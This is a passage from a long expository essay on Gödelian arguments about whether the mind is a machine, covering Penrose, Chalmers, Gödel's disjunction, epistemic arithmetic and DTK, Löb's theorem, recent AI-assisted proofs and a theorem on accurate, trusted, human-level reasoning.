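2. The methods of proof open to people are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the statement "I am F" as an extra axiom. By supposition this statement is true, so F′ is sound too.
4. The Gödel sentence of F′, G(F′), is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it.
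5. But I have just derived G(F′) from the supposition that I am F, using methods open to people. F has all those methods, and F′ also has the supposition, so F′ can prove G(F′).
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so I am not F.

The steps don't depend on which system F is, so Penrose applies the conclusion to every formal system a person could be shown.

This argument avoids the usual objection to Lucas, that he could not know whether the mechanist's machine was consistent. Nobody has to examine F, because its soundness follows from the soundness of human proof and the supposition that F is what people use. The steps would be the same even if F were a simulation of a brain with a hundred billion neurons, however obscure. The argument also does not require anyone to discover by introspection which system they are. Chalmers thought it free of the obvious flaws in earlier Gödelian arguments,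 and noted the natural response that F itself should be able to reason the same way.

The argument establishes less than step 6 suggests. In Chalmers's version, the reasoner *knows* "I am F" and can use it as a premise to assert G(F′) outright, which produces the contradiction. Someone who is F without knowing it can establish only the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)". F can establish this conditional too, so the person asserts nothing that F cannot. The argument therefore shows at most that I cannot know that I am F. A mechanist can accept this, because mechanism requires only that some machine matches the idealised mind, not that anybody can identify it.

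Penrose objected that the supposition is enough even if nobody knows it to be true. F′ contains the supposition, and the conditional is the kind of insight F should capture. He concluded that people cannot *be* any system they could come to know, whether or not they ever believe they are that system. But the conditional is only as certain as step 2, that the methods of proof available to people are sound. Chalmers argues that certainty about one's own consistency by itself leads to a contradiction, even for a reasoner that is not a machine. If he is right, Penrose cannot use step 2 to reach the stronger conclusion.

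Even the weaker conclusion would be important because, as Chalmers points out, it would prevent people from ever discovering by experiment which system they are. But this seems to apply only to knowledge certain enough to serve as an axiom. A neuroscientist who was 99% sure of being F would have good scientific evidence for it, but would not be justified in adding "I am F" to the axioms of mathematics.

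### A chess position designed to defeat computers

Penrose also claims that computers lack understanding, which is easier to test. In 1996 he predicted that a computer without genuine understanding would in most cases "eventually be found out" under sensitive enough questioning. He did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could hold an easy, intelligent-sounding conversation like the robot in his dialogue. Language models now converse in this way, so that expectation was wrong. His claim about understanding is broader, and his supporters have looked for other tests of it.

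In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a chess position in which White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but pawns hem in the queen and rooks, and all three bishops are on dark squares. The white king can move around on the light squares, where no bishop can check it. ChessBase's *a chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* quotes the announcement, in which the institute said that an average player should be able to see that White can draw, while a chess computer would normally consider the position a win for Black.

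The evaluations were indeed wrong. *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?*, an article on Chess.com, reported that after five minutes the engine Stockfish 8 still put Black ahead by the equivalent of 28 pawns, or about three queens. The institute had also said that White might win. International Master Sagar Shah found after about ten minutes, in *chess position by roger penrose*, that White can't force a win because Black can keep moving the bishops.

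In an explanation reprinted in Futility Closet's *black and white 256* (2020), Penrose agreed that neither side can win if both play perfectly. He also conceded that when readers tried the position on engines such as Fritz and Stockfish, the programs played correctly and drew, although they evaluated the position as better for Black. He maintained that they still did not understand it. That is a reasonable description of a program that counts pieces and looks twenty moves ahead without detecting that nothing can change, but the evidence for it was the programs' numerical evaluation, since their moves were correct.

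Later work suggests that the weakness belonged to particular programs. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) started from AlphaZero, which learns chess by playing against itself. They suggested that such a system settles on one good way of playing, which can fail in positions unlike those it met in training. They trained one network to act as a team of players and rewarded most of the players for reaching positions unlike those their teammates reached. The team solved more puzzles than AlphaZero, including some of what the researchers call Penrose positions. One of their measures counts a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer. This is generous, because in a real game the team would also need a way to choose which player's move to use. The researchers therefore tested ways of choosing between players, and the resulting team was 50 points stronger than AlphaZero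 on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

Chess is a poor example of an uncomputable problem because it has finitely many positions. A program with enough time and memory could work backwards from the final positions and evaluate every position perfectly. When an engine misjudges a position that people judge correctly, it is using a worse heuristic than they are.

### What machines have proved

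Mathematics is a fairer test of Penrose's claim. Natarajan Shankar completed a machine-checked proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem in 1986, using the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, and Lawrence Paulson did the same for both incompleteness theorems in 2013 with the proof assistant Isabelle. In each case a person planned the proof, and the software filled in and checked the details. A machine can therefore check the reasoning that is supposed to show its limits, including the proof that if a system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. This doesn't count against Penrose's argument, because he never doubted that a formal system can prove that conditional statement.

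By late 2026, AI systems were also finding their own proofs. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI said that scores on its existing mathematics benchmarks had become too high to measure further progress. The company then expanded its tests on research problems.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, most of them on open problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

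Checking has gone more slowly. About 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more manuscripts, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

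Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That would help judge the model's ability, since a list of successes does not show how it does on a typical problem.

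Lean confirms that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but a person still has to check that this is the statement everyone cares about. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

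The most thoroughly checked of the major results came from another company, Anthropic. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the 17-million-line proof with the company's model Claude. A day later two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof after running several independent checkers, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

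Alpöge contributed a good deal himself. He adapted a method Sergei Stepanov used on a similar problem in 1969, replacing a step that doesn't work for whole numbers with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge admitted he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Fields Medalist James Maynard said that no human yet fully understands the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

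### From particular abilities to what is possible in principle

The Riemann hypothesis is especially relevant to Penrose because, like Goldbach's conjecture, it is equivalent to a P-sentence. Penrose considered a computer that answers such questions from a stored list. He argued that whoever wrote the list would need understanding to get the answers right, so the computer's success would be the programmer's. This explanation does not fit a proof that nobody had before a machine helped find it.

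He could still say that the understanding came from people less directly, through the mathematics on which the models were trained. The mathematician Ana Caraiani called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article. But human mathematicians also learn from their predecessors, and nobody concludes that they lack understanding.

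A better argument for Penrose is that some of these proofs don't seem to convey any ideas. He wrote that mathematicians care much more about the idea behind a proof than about the symbols on the page. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's October proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture simplifies his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood it. Still, people's difficulty in understanding a proof is weak evidence about whether the machine understood anything. The proof does show that a machine can help establish deep results before people grasp the reasons for them, which is hard to reconcile with the view that only conscious insight can lead to such results.

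None of this refutes Penrose's two arguments. They concern everything that an idealised mind could establish with unlimited time, while a machine's record, like a person's, is always finite. No list of theorems can therefore show that a machine matches the whole of human mathematics. Penrose also claims that, for any formal system people know to be sound, they can see truths that cannot be proved in it. The machine proofs do not bear on this claim, because whatever Lean verifies is by definition a theorem of the formal system on which Lean is based.

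The theorems that human mathematicians have published are also finite in number, and nearly all of them follow from the standard axioms of set theory, so they do not show that people can go beyond every machine. Predictions that computers will never prove a certain kind of theorem or hold a certain kind of conversation can turn out to be wrong, and some have. But Penrose's claim is about what is possible in principle, so a critic has to find a fault in his reasoning to refute it. The fault is most likely to be in the premise that people can know their own methods of proof to be sound.

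## Gödel's either-or conclusion

Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion from his theorems than Lucas or Penrose did. He presented it in his Gibbs Lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951. He argued that either the human mind infinitely surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof could ever solve, or possibly both. Philosophers call this *Gödel's disjunction*. He never published the lecture himself, and it appeared in his collected works in 1995, seventeen years after his death.

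The unsolvable problems Gödel had in mind are ordinary questions about the whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. He also allowed that both parts of his either-or conclusion might be true.

### From the theorems to the disjunction

Gödel distinguished *objective* mathematics, which is everything true in mathematics, from *subjective* mathematics, which is everything that people can demonstrate. The incompleteness theorems show that no sound formal system contains all of objective mathematics. They do not show the same for subjective mathematics, which might fit into a single system. He reached the disjunction by asking what would follow if it did:

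1. Suppose that some machine prints exactly the absolutely provable statements of arithmetic, those that an idealised mind could prove by any means.
2. An idealised mind proves only truths, so the machine prints only truths, and its output is consistent.
3. The output includes ordinary arithmetic and everything that follows from it by logic. By the second incompleteness theorem, the machine therefore never prints the statement that its own output is consistent, although this statement is true.
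4. The idealised mind proves only what the machine prints, so it cannot prove the statement either. It cannot refute the statement, because the negation is false.
5. So either there is no such machine, or at least one truth of arithmetic is *absolutely undecidable*, meaning that an idealised mind can neither prove nor refute it.

The undecidable statement in step 4, like the consistency of ZFC, amounts to a question about whether a program halts. A program that searches the machine's output for a contradiction never stops, but no human could ever prove this. Even if mathematicians read every line of the program, tested it for centuries and became very confident that it never stops, they would still have no proof.

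Lucas's argument requires people to know that the mechanist's machine is consistent, and most of his critics attacked that requirement. Gödel's argument requires only that the idealised mind is sound, whether or not anybody knows it. Even soundness is more than he needed, because consistency is enough. By Rosser's version of the first theorem, every consistent machine with enough arithmetic leaves some statement neither proved nor refuted, and either that statement or its negation is true. The disjunction therefore holds for any consistent idealised mind. It fails for an inconsistent one, because such a mind would prove every statement, and a simple machine can do that too.

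In exchange, Gödel's conclusion is weaker, because a mechanist can accept the whole argument and choose the second half of the either-or. Gödel saw that he could not rule this out. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* explains that he held, as Penrose did later, that no formal system people know to be sound contains all the mathematics they can prove. But a finite rule might still produce every axiom that people find evident, as long as they could never be certain that it produces only correct ones. The mind would then be a machine that cannot fully understand its own working, and it might mistake this inability for a lack of limits. Benacerraf made much the same point against Lucas sixteen years later.

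### The half that Gödel believed

Gödel was convinced that the mind is not a machine and that no mathematical problem is absolutely unsolvable. According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel had already claimed in 1939 that machines can never replace mathematicians. But he did not think he could prove that the mind is not a machine, and he claimed to have established only the disjunction.

Cheng (2019), in *Gödel’s incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, traces Gödel's conviction to a "rationalistic optimism" he shared with the mathematician David Hilbert, who believed people can solve every mathematical problem. If they can, the second half of the disjunction is false, so the first half must be true. Gödel also saw proof as a creative activity in which people keep finding new axioms. In a later note, he criticized Turing for ignoring that the mind is "not static, but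 constantly developing".

Gödel's grounds for believing that the mind surpasses any machine are weak. Mathematicians have solved only finitely many problems, and their success so far does not show that they could solve every problem. The mind's ability to develop does not distinguish it from a machine either, because a program that keeps adding axioms is still one machine.

Gödel thought that each half of the disjunction was "very decidedly opposed to materialist philosophy". The brain appears to be a finite machine made of neurons and their connections, so a mind that surpassed every finite machine would be more than the working of a brain. He argued that if there are instead absolutely unsolvable problems, mathematics is not a human creation, because creators know all the properties of what they create. Mathematical objects would then exist independently of us.

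Neither inference is secure. The argument about the brain also needs the physical claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever a brain can. Penrose rejects this claim, so he can hold that minds surpass Turing machines and are entirely physical. The argument about creation relies on a doubtful principle, since people often make things without knowing all their properties. For example, people invented the rules for Turing machines, but nobody has proved whether Antihydra ever stops. Gödel could reply that the answer must then be independent of us. Someone who thinks mathematics is invented can answer that invented rules have consequences nobody has worked out.

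### Axioms for absolute provability

The five-step argument uses the idea of absolute provability without defining it. Logicians do not have a definition that most of them accept, but they can state principles that the idea should satisfy and see what follows. John Myhill proposed a system of this kind in 1960, and William Reinhardt and Stewart Shapiro developed the approach in the 1980s. They add a symbol K to the language of arithmetic, where K(*P*) means that the statement *P* is absolutely provable. The basic axioms are:

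- K(*P*), whenever *P* is a truth of elementary logic.
- If K(*P* → *Q*) and K(*P*), then K(*Q*).
- If K(*P*), then *P*.
- If K(*P*), then K(K(*P*)).

The idealised mind knows all of elementary logic, draws every logical conclusion from what it has proved, and proves only truths. Whenever it proves something, it can also prove that it has done so. Adding the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and the assumption that all of these axioms are absolutely provable, gives a system called epistemic arithmetic, or EA. A larger system, EAT, adds the usual axioms for truth, which apply only to statements that do not mention truth.

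K attaches directly to a statement, as the word "not" does. If it were a property of the numbers that stand for statements, Gödel's method would produce a statement *S* equivalent to "*S* is not absolutely provable". If *S* were absolutely provable, it would be true by the third axiom, and so it would not be absolutely provable. Hence *S* is not absolutely provable, and is therefore true. But this reasoning proves *S* from absolutely provable axioms, so *S* is absolutely provable, which is a contradiction.

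Gödel took paradoxes of this kind seriously. He told the philosopher Hao Wang that clearing them up would give "a clear proof that mind is not machine". EAT avoids them by limiting what K and the truth axioms apply to.

Reinhardt showed that EAT proves Gödel's disjunction. The proof follows the same five steps. The first two axioms and the axioms of arithmetic ensure that the second incompleteness theorem applies to the supposed machine, and the third axiom ensures that its output is true. General statements about everything absolutely provable require the truth axioms. Koellner concludes that, in this sense at least, Gödel was right to call the disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

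### Knowing that one is a machine, but not which one

With K it is possible to separate three claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Weak mechanism:** some machine prints exactly the absolutely provable statements of arithmetic.
- **Strong mechanism:** it is absolutely provable that some machine does this.
- **Super strong mechanism:** there is a particular machine for which it is absolutely provable that *this* machine does it.

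Strong and super strong mechanism differ as knowing that some ticket in a raffle will win differs from knowing which ticket it will be.

Reinhardt proved that super strong mechanism contradicts EAT. Suppose an idealised mind could prove that a particular machine M prints exactly what the mind can prove. The mind can also prove that whatever it proves is true, because the third axiom is absolutely provable. It could therefore prove that M prints only truths, which implies that M's output is consistent. M would then have to print the statement of its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

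However, Reinhardt also proved that weak mechanism is consistent with EAT. He conjectured that strong mechanism is too, and Timothy Carlson proved this in 2000 with a much more elaborate construction. These axioms therefore allow an idealised mind to know for certain that it is a machine, provided it cannot know which one.

An example shows why the axioms allow weak mechanism. Suppose that "absolutely provable" just meant "provable in EAT". A program can list the theorems of EAT, so the idealised mind would be a machine. All the axioms for K still hold under this reading, though the third takes some work to check because it requires that EAT proves only truths. The consistency of EAT would then be an absolutely undecidable truth. Nobody would seriously propose this reading, because people have good reasons to believe that EAT is consistent, but the axioms do not exclude it.

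They also allow the opposite extreme. If "absolutely provable" meant "true", every axiom for K would hold trivially. There would be no absolutely undecidable statements, and no machine could match the idealised mind, because no program lists all the truths of arithmetic. Gödel believed both claims. EAT therefore proves that at least one half of the disjunction is true without settling either half.

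These results show that an argument against mechanism needs some assumption that EAT lacks. They do not make mechanism more likely. Koellner thinks that EAT contains every assumption that Lucas and others with similar arguments have stated, and he finds it hard to see what they might have left unstated. The most plausible unstated assumption is that people can always tell whether a machine is consistent. But an idealised mind with this ability could solve the halting problem, so anyone who assumes it has already assumed that the mind is not a machine.

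Penrose's second argument needs a richer system than EAT because it involves claims about the truth and provability of statements that themselves mention truth and provability. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, studies a system called DTK that can express such claims without contradiction. DTK proves Gödel's disjunction but cannot prove or refute either half. Adding stronger principles about absolute provability does not change this, and Koellner gives reasons to expect the same from any plausible change to the theory of truth.

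This counts against Gödel's hope that a solution to the paradoxes would also prove that the mind is not a machine. DTK is one way to avoid the paradoxes, but it does not yield that proof. Someone might still find a better theory of absolute provability, but it would need a new principle about what minds can do, and a mechanist could ask for evidence of that principle.

### Whether the terms are clear enough

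A formal proof of the disjunction applies to human beings only if "absolutely provable" refers to a definite set of statements. Solomon Feferman doubted in 2006 that many mathematicians would find the concept of the human mind mathematically clear. Koellner also has doubts, starting with the first axiom for K, under which the mind knows all of elementary logic. He compares the debate to Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario at the start and everything then proceeds rationally.

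Koellner grants the axioms to his opponents for the sake of argument, which strengthens his negative results but does not support the disjunction. Someone who uses the disjunction to learn about real minds needs the axioms to be true of some definite idealised mind, so granting them for the sake of argument is not enough.

Gödel's defenders could reply that an idea can support a theorem without being defined. Mathematicians reason about truth in arithmetic using axioms, and the proof in EAT works for every reading of K that satisfies the axioms, so one does not need to decide exactly what people can prove. The logic is right, but the reply depends on at least one of these readings describing human mathematical ability, and the objection is that perhaps none does.

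Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, takes this objection further by pointing out that the mathematical part of the disjunction is almost trivial. No program lists all the truths of arithmetic, so any set of arithmetical statements either differs from the set of all truths or cannot be listed by a program. Gödel's conclusion comes from applying this to the set of statements people can demonstrate. But applying it to the set of statements provable in some sound formal system gives an equally valid disjunction that has nothing to do with minds.

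Avron concludes that purely mathematical theorems can never settle a question that is not purely mathematical, and that Gödel was therefore wrong to call the disjunction a mathematically established fact. This is strictly correct, but mathematics often settles questions about the world with the help of an undisputed premise. Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that nobody could walk through Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. His proof relied on a map of the city as well as on mathematics, and nobody thinks the conclusion uncertain for that reason. So Avron's principle alone does not refute Gödel, whose claim depends on whether the premise about minds is as certain as the map of Königsberg.

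Avron gives several reasons to think that it is not. Mathematicians disagree about which proofs are valid. Constructivists reject the principle that every statement is either true or false, which other mathematicians use freely, and some set theorists accept axioms about very large infinite sets that Avron cannot see to be true. These disagreements can affect arithmetic, since anyone who knows that such an axiom is true also knows that a particular program that searches for a contradiction never stops. Certainty also comes in degrees. Most mathematicians would trust a proof in Peano arithmetic more than one in ZFC, and it is unclear how certain a proof must be to count as absolute.

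Choosing a definite standard, such as provability in ZFC, avoids some of these problems. The disjunction then becomes clear, but its second half only repeats the incompleteness theorem for ZFC, and we learn nothing new about people. Avron thinks that, in general, the more interesting a version of the disjunction is, the less clear its meaning is.

Gödel told Wang that by "mind" he meant an individual mind with an unlimited lifespan, not the collective mind of the species. The distinction matters because a community might be able to prove a set of theorems that no single machine could, even if each member were a machine. For every truth of arithmetic there is some machine that prints it, so an endless supply of different machines could together print all the truths and no falsehoods, which no single machine can do.

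An individual mind changes as it learns from other people and from the world. Avron doubts that an immortal Archimedes working alone would ever have discovered Gödel's theorems. He argues that there is no single "mind of Gödel", only Gödel's mind at a particular time, and that the fair comparison is with a robot that also learns and forgets. If Lucas learned from experiments which formal system had captured his abilities a year earlier, he could come to accept its Gödel sentence, but he would be relying on outside information that a robot could use too.

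## Whether a reasoner can know that its own reasoning is sound

Gödel had to assume only that an idealised mind is consistent, but Lucas and Penrose must also assume that people know their own reasoning is consistent or sound. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this further assumption look much more questionable, although it seems natural because nobody would accept a proof while thinking that its methods lead to falsehoods.

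### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system with enough arithmetic, and let Prov(*P*) be the arithmetical statement that F proves *P*. Löb's theorem is:

If F proves Prov(*P*) → *P*, then F proves *P*.

The formula Prov(*P*) → *P* means that if F proves *P*, then *P* is true, so it expresses trust in F about *P* alone. F proves this formula only when it also proves *P*, even though the formula implies neither that *P* is true nor that F proves it. For example, if Peano arithmetic (PA) could prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove Goldbach's conjecture.

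Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that F proves Prov(*P*) → *P*, and add the negation of *P* to F as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves both Prov(*P*) → *P* and the negation of *P*, so it proves that F does not prove *P*. But if F does not prove *P*, adding the negation of *P* to F cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged system can prove this too, so it proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding the negation of *P* to F leads to a contradiction, F proves *P*.

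Gödel's theorem is also a special case of Löb's. If *P* is the statement 0 = 1, then Prov(*P*) → *P* means that F is consistent, and F can prove it only if F proves 0 = 1. A formal system that proved Prov(*P*) → *P* for every statement *P* would therefore prove every statement. The same difficulty arises for an AI system that has to prove its successor's reasoning sound before building the successor.

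### A contradiction that does not depend on being a machine

Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's nine critics in *Psyche*, suggested to Chalmers an argument that adapts Löb's reasoning to any reasoner with ordinary powers of reflection, whether or not it is a machine. The argument undermines a reply that an opponent of mechanism might make, that Löb's theorem is one more example of something people can do and formal systems cannot.

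Let B(*P*) mean that the reasoner believes *P*, counting only unassailable beliefs. The reasoner can do elementary logic and arithmetic, and Chalmers makes four further assumptions:

1. If the reasoner can assert *P*, it can also assert B(*P*).
2. It can assert that if B(*P*) and B(*P* → *Q*), then B(*Q*).
3. It can assert that if B(*P*), then B(B(*P*)).
4. It can assert that it is consistent, which means that it does not believe 0 = 1.

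In other words, the reasoner can report its own beliefs, knows that it draws logical conclusions from them, and is certain that they contain no contradiction. Gödel's method now produces a statement G that is equivalent to "the reasoner does not believe G". The method works for any property of the numbers that stand for statements, even if no program can tell which numbers have the property. In a slightly shortened form of the derivation, the reasoner can assert each of these lines:

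5. G ↔ not B(G), by Gödel's construction.
6. B(G) → B(not B(G)). The reasoner believes line 5, so if it believed G, it would also believe what follows (assumptions 1 and 2).
7. B(G) → B(B(G)), from assumption 3.
8. B(G) → B(0 = 1). By lines 6 and 7, a reasoner who believed G would hold two contradictory beliefs, and anything follows from a contradiction.
9. Not B(G), from line 8 and the assumption of consistency.
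10. G, from lines 5 and 9.
11. B(G), from line 10 and assumption 1.

Lines 9 and 11 contradict each other. The reasoner works out that believing G would make it inconsistent. Because it is certain that it is consistent, it concludes that it does not believe G. But G is equivalent to that conclusion, so the reasoner now believes G.

None of the lines depends on a program that can list the reasoner's beliefs, so even a mind that surpassed every Turing machine would run into the same contradiction if it met the four assumptions. The paradox of absolute provability in the previous section used the assumption that everything absolutely provable is true. Here it is enough that the reasoner is certain of its own consistency, which is a weaker condition.

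At least one assumption must be rejected, and Chalmers thinks it should be the last. In his view, people may well be sound, but they cannot know it unassailably. The first three assumptions are also idealisations, since real people miss many consequences of their beliefs. A real mathematician could therefore be certain of being consistent and never notice a problem. Penrose cannot easily appeal to this limitation, because his arguments concern an idealised mathematician who can follow Gödel's reasoning to the end.

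The derivation does not apply to ordinary confidence. Someone who is 99.9% sure of being consistent has not established line 9 beyond doubt, so the later lines do not follow. Logical induction relies on this kind of confidence, assigning probabilities that approach 1 to each bounded statement of consistency but not to the full statement. Mathematicians can trust their methods as people trust a bridge, and the derivation applies to them only if they treat that trust as something they have proved.

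### Penrose's reply

In his second argument, Penrose supposes that a formal system F captures human proof and assumes that human proof is sound. He derives a contradiction and rejects the supposition about F. But a proof by contradiction counts against a supposition only if the other premises are consistent without it. Chalmers argues that they are not, because certainty about one's own soundness leads to a contradiction even without F, so Penrose rejected the wrong assumption.

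Penrose found this hard to accept. He replied that the purpose of a mathematical proof is to produce belief, so mathematicians who use a set of methods must also believe those methods are sound. He thought the contradiction arose because Chalmers let the reasoner have beliefs about statements of every kind. Mathematicians can reason safely about sets and sets of sets, but they get a contradiction if they reason about the set of all sets. In the same way, he argued, a reasoner can trust itself as long as there is some limit on the statements it asserts.

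Penrose proposed limiting the reasoner's assertions to P-sentences, which state that a particular program never stops. He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true P-sentence and no false ones. No machine could do this, but the idea is not contradictory, and the reasoner can privately reflect that everything it asserts is true. For this reasoner, the statement G in Chalmers's derivation is equivalent to "G is not a true P-sentence". That statement is not itself a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to assert it.

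For a machine, by contrast, "this program never prints G" is a P-sentence. A machine that knew its own program and acted on its self-trust would print G and so make a false assertion. Penrose concluded that a reasoner who can trust itself about P-sentences and follow Gödel's argument is not a machine.

His example shows that self-trust is not always contradictory. But his imaginary reasoner can answer every halting question, and nobody thinks that people can. If people are machines, their trust in their own methods is not unassailable knowledge. Penrose needs a reason to think that this trust is unassailable knowledge, and mathematicians' confidence in their proofs does not provide one, because a machine could be equally confident.

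The restriction also does not fit Penrose's own argument. "I am F" and the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)" are statements about human abilities, not about whether a program stops. Penrose reaches a contradiction only because F is supposed to capture the human insight that this conditional is true. If F outputs only P-sentences, it can fail to produce the conditional without contradiction.

### Formal versions of the second argument

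Penrose wrote in 1996 that he would like to see a professional logician's commentary on these questions, and several logicians have since provided one. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003), Shapiro observed that Penrose's argument seems to use an unrestricted notion of truth, on which "*P* is true" is equivalent to *P* for every statement *P*. The *liar sentence*, a statement L that is equivalent to "L is not true", makes this notion inconsistent. Shapiro found that the usual ways of restricting truth either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

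In *Penrose’s New Argument and Paradox*, Stern rebuilt the argument line by line to find out what it needs. The simplest version uses two principles, that everything absolutely provable is true and that whatever one has proved is absolutely provable. When these apply to statements that themselves mention absolute provability, they are inconsistent for the reason given in the previous section. Stern therefore tried a version with a separate notion of truth, which needs three principles about it:

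- If *P*, then *P* is true.
- Whatever follows logically from truths is true.
- An arithmetical statement is true if and only if it holds.

The argument needs the principle about logical consequences because F′ contains everything that follows from F together with "I am F". These three principles are also inconsistent. If L held, it would be true by the first principle, but L is equivalent to the statement that L is not true. So L does not hold, which means that L is true. By the first principle, the negation of L is also true. Anything follows from L and its negation together, so 0 = 1 is true, and by the last principle 0 = 1 holds.

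Stern then restricted the first principle to statements that do not mention truth, and limited the principles about absolute provability in the same way, but the result was still inconsistent. He concluded that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of Penrose's argument. This supports Chalmers's diagnosis, because the premises are contradictory even without assuming that the mind is a machine.

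Koellner instead started with a consistent theory, the system DTK from the previous section. DTK adds a notion of *determinate* statements to those of truth and absolute provability. All arithmetical statements are determinate, but paradoxical statements such as the liar sentence are not. In DTK, "*P* is true" is equivalent to *P* only if *P* is determinate, and one can infer "*P* is absolutely provable" from a proof of *P* only after proving that *P* is determinate.

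For example, DTK proves the paradoxical statement S from the previous section, which is equivalent to "S is not absolutely provable". But if DTK is consistent, it cannot prove that S is determinate, so it does not follow that S is absolutely provable, and there is no paradox.

Penrose's argument is invalid in DTK. Koellner identified two steps that illegitimately apply the rules for truth and for absolute provability to statements that are not determinate. Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, think that both steps become legitimate if "I am F" means only that F proves the same *arithmetical* statements as people can. The weaker conclusion is then only that, if F matches people in arithmetic, people can know some determinate statement outside arithmetic that F cannot prove.

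Corradini and Galvan later add, in *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), that DTK proves that no formal system matches everything people can know. However, that claim is indeterminate, so nobody can conclude within DTK that it is true. They also accept Koellner's result that DTK cannot prove the corresponding claim about arithmetic. DTK leaves open whether a machine could equal people in arithmetic or even surpass them. If it surpassed them, people could not know that the machine is consistent.

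Corradini and Galvan take the non-arithmetical statement as evidence that minds and machines differ. But mechanism, in the sense used here, concerns only mathematical statements, so this one does not affect it. DTK also assumes the idealised mind knows that its arithmetical proofs are sound. If the mind then knows something about itself that F cannot prove, this may only reflect that assumption.

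An argument with Penrose's conclusion can succeed in a different theory of truth. *Proving that the Mind is Not a Machine?* (Stern 2018) gives one in KF, a theory named after Saul Kripke and Solomon Feferman. In KF, if *P* is true then *P* holds, but the reverse can fail, and "*P* or *Q*" is true only if *P* is true or *Q* is true. Stern adds the principle that everything absolutely provable is true, and supposes that the absolutely provable statements are exactly the theorems of some formal system F with classical logic. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "L is not true". Since F's logic is classical, F proves "L or not L", so "L or not L" is true. Then either L is true or its negation is. If L is true, L holds, and so L is not true. If its negation is true, L does not hold, which means that L is true, and so L holds. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such system F.

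The reasoning is valid, but Stern does not find it convincing. It relies on what he calls a pathological feature of KF: the theory proves "L or not L" and also proves that this statement is not true. Such a theory is a poor basis for an argument about what people can know to be true. The argument is also not specific to machines. The only fact it uses about F is that F proves "L or not L", so it would equally rule out a mind that surpasses every machine but accepts classical logic.

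### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Other people can sometimes trust a reasoner in a way that the reasoner cannot trust itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, base a theorem about AI systems on this difference. They define three terms:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* by a group of people if they all assume that it is accurate, for whatever reason.
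- A system is *human-level* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human being has a provably correct solution.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can be all three at once. Let `A` be a system that judges whether programs always stop, and suppose for simplicity that it always returns the same answer to the same question. A programmer can then write:

```
program w:
    if A(w) = "always stops" then loop forever
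    else stop
```

If `A` answered "always stops", `w` would loop forever and the answer would be false. An accurate `A` therefore gives some other answer, and `w` stops. People who trust `A` can follow this short proof and conclude that `w` stops, but `A` can never give that answer, so it is not human-level. For systems that answer at random or sometimes run forever, Panigrahy and Sharan use a more complicated program that checks a written record of `A`'s run instead of running `A`. An accurate system still has no chance of giving the right answer about this program.

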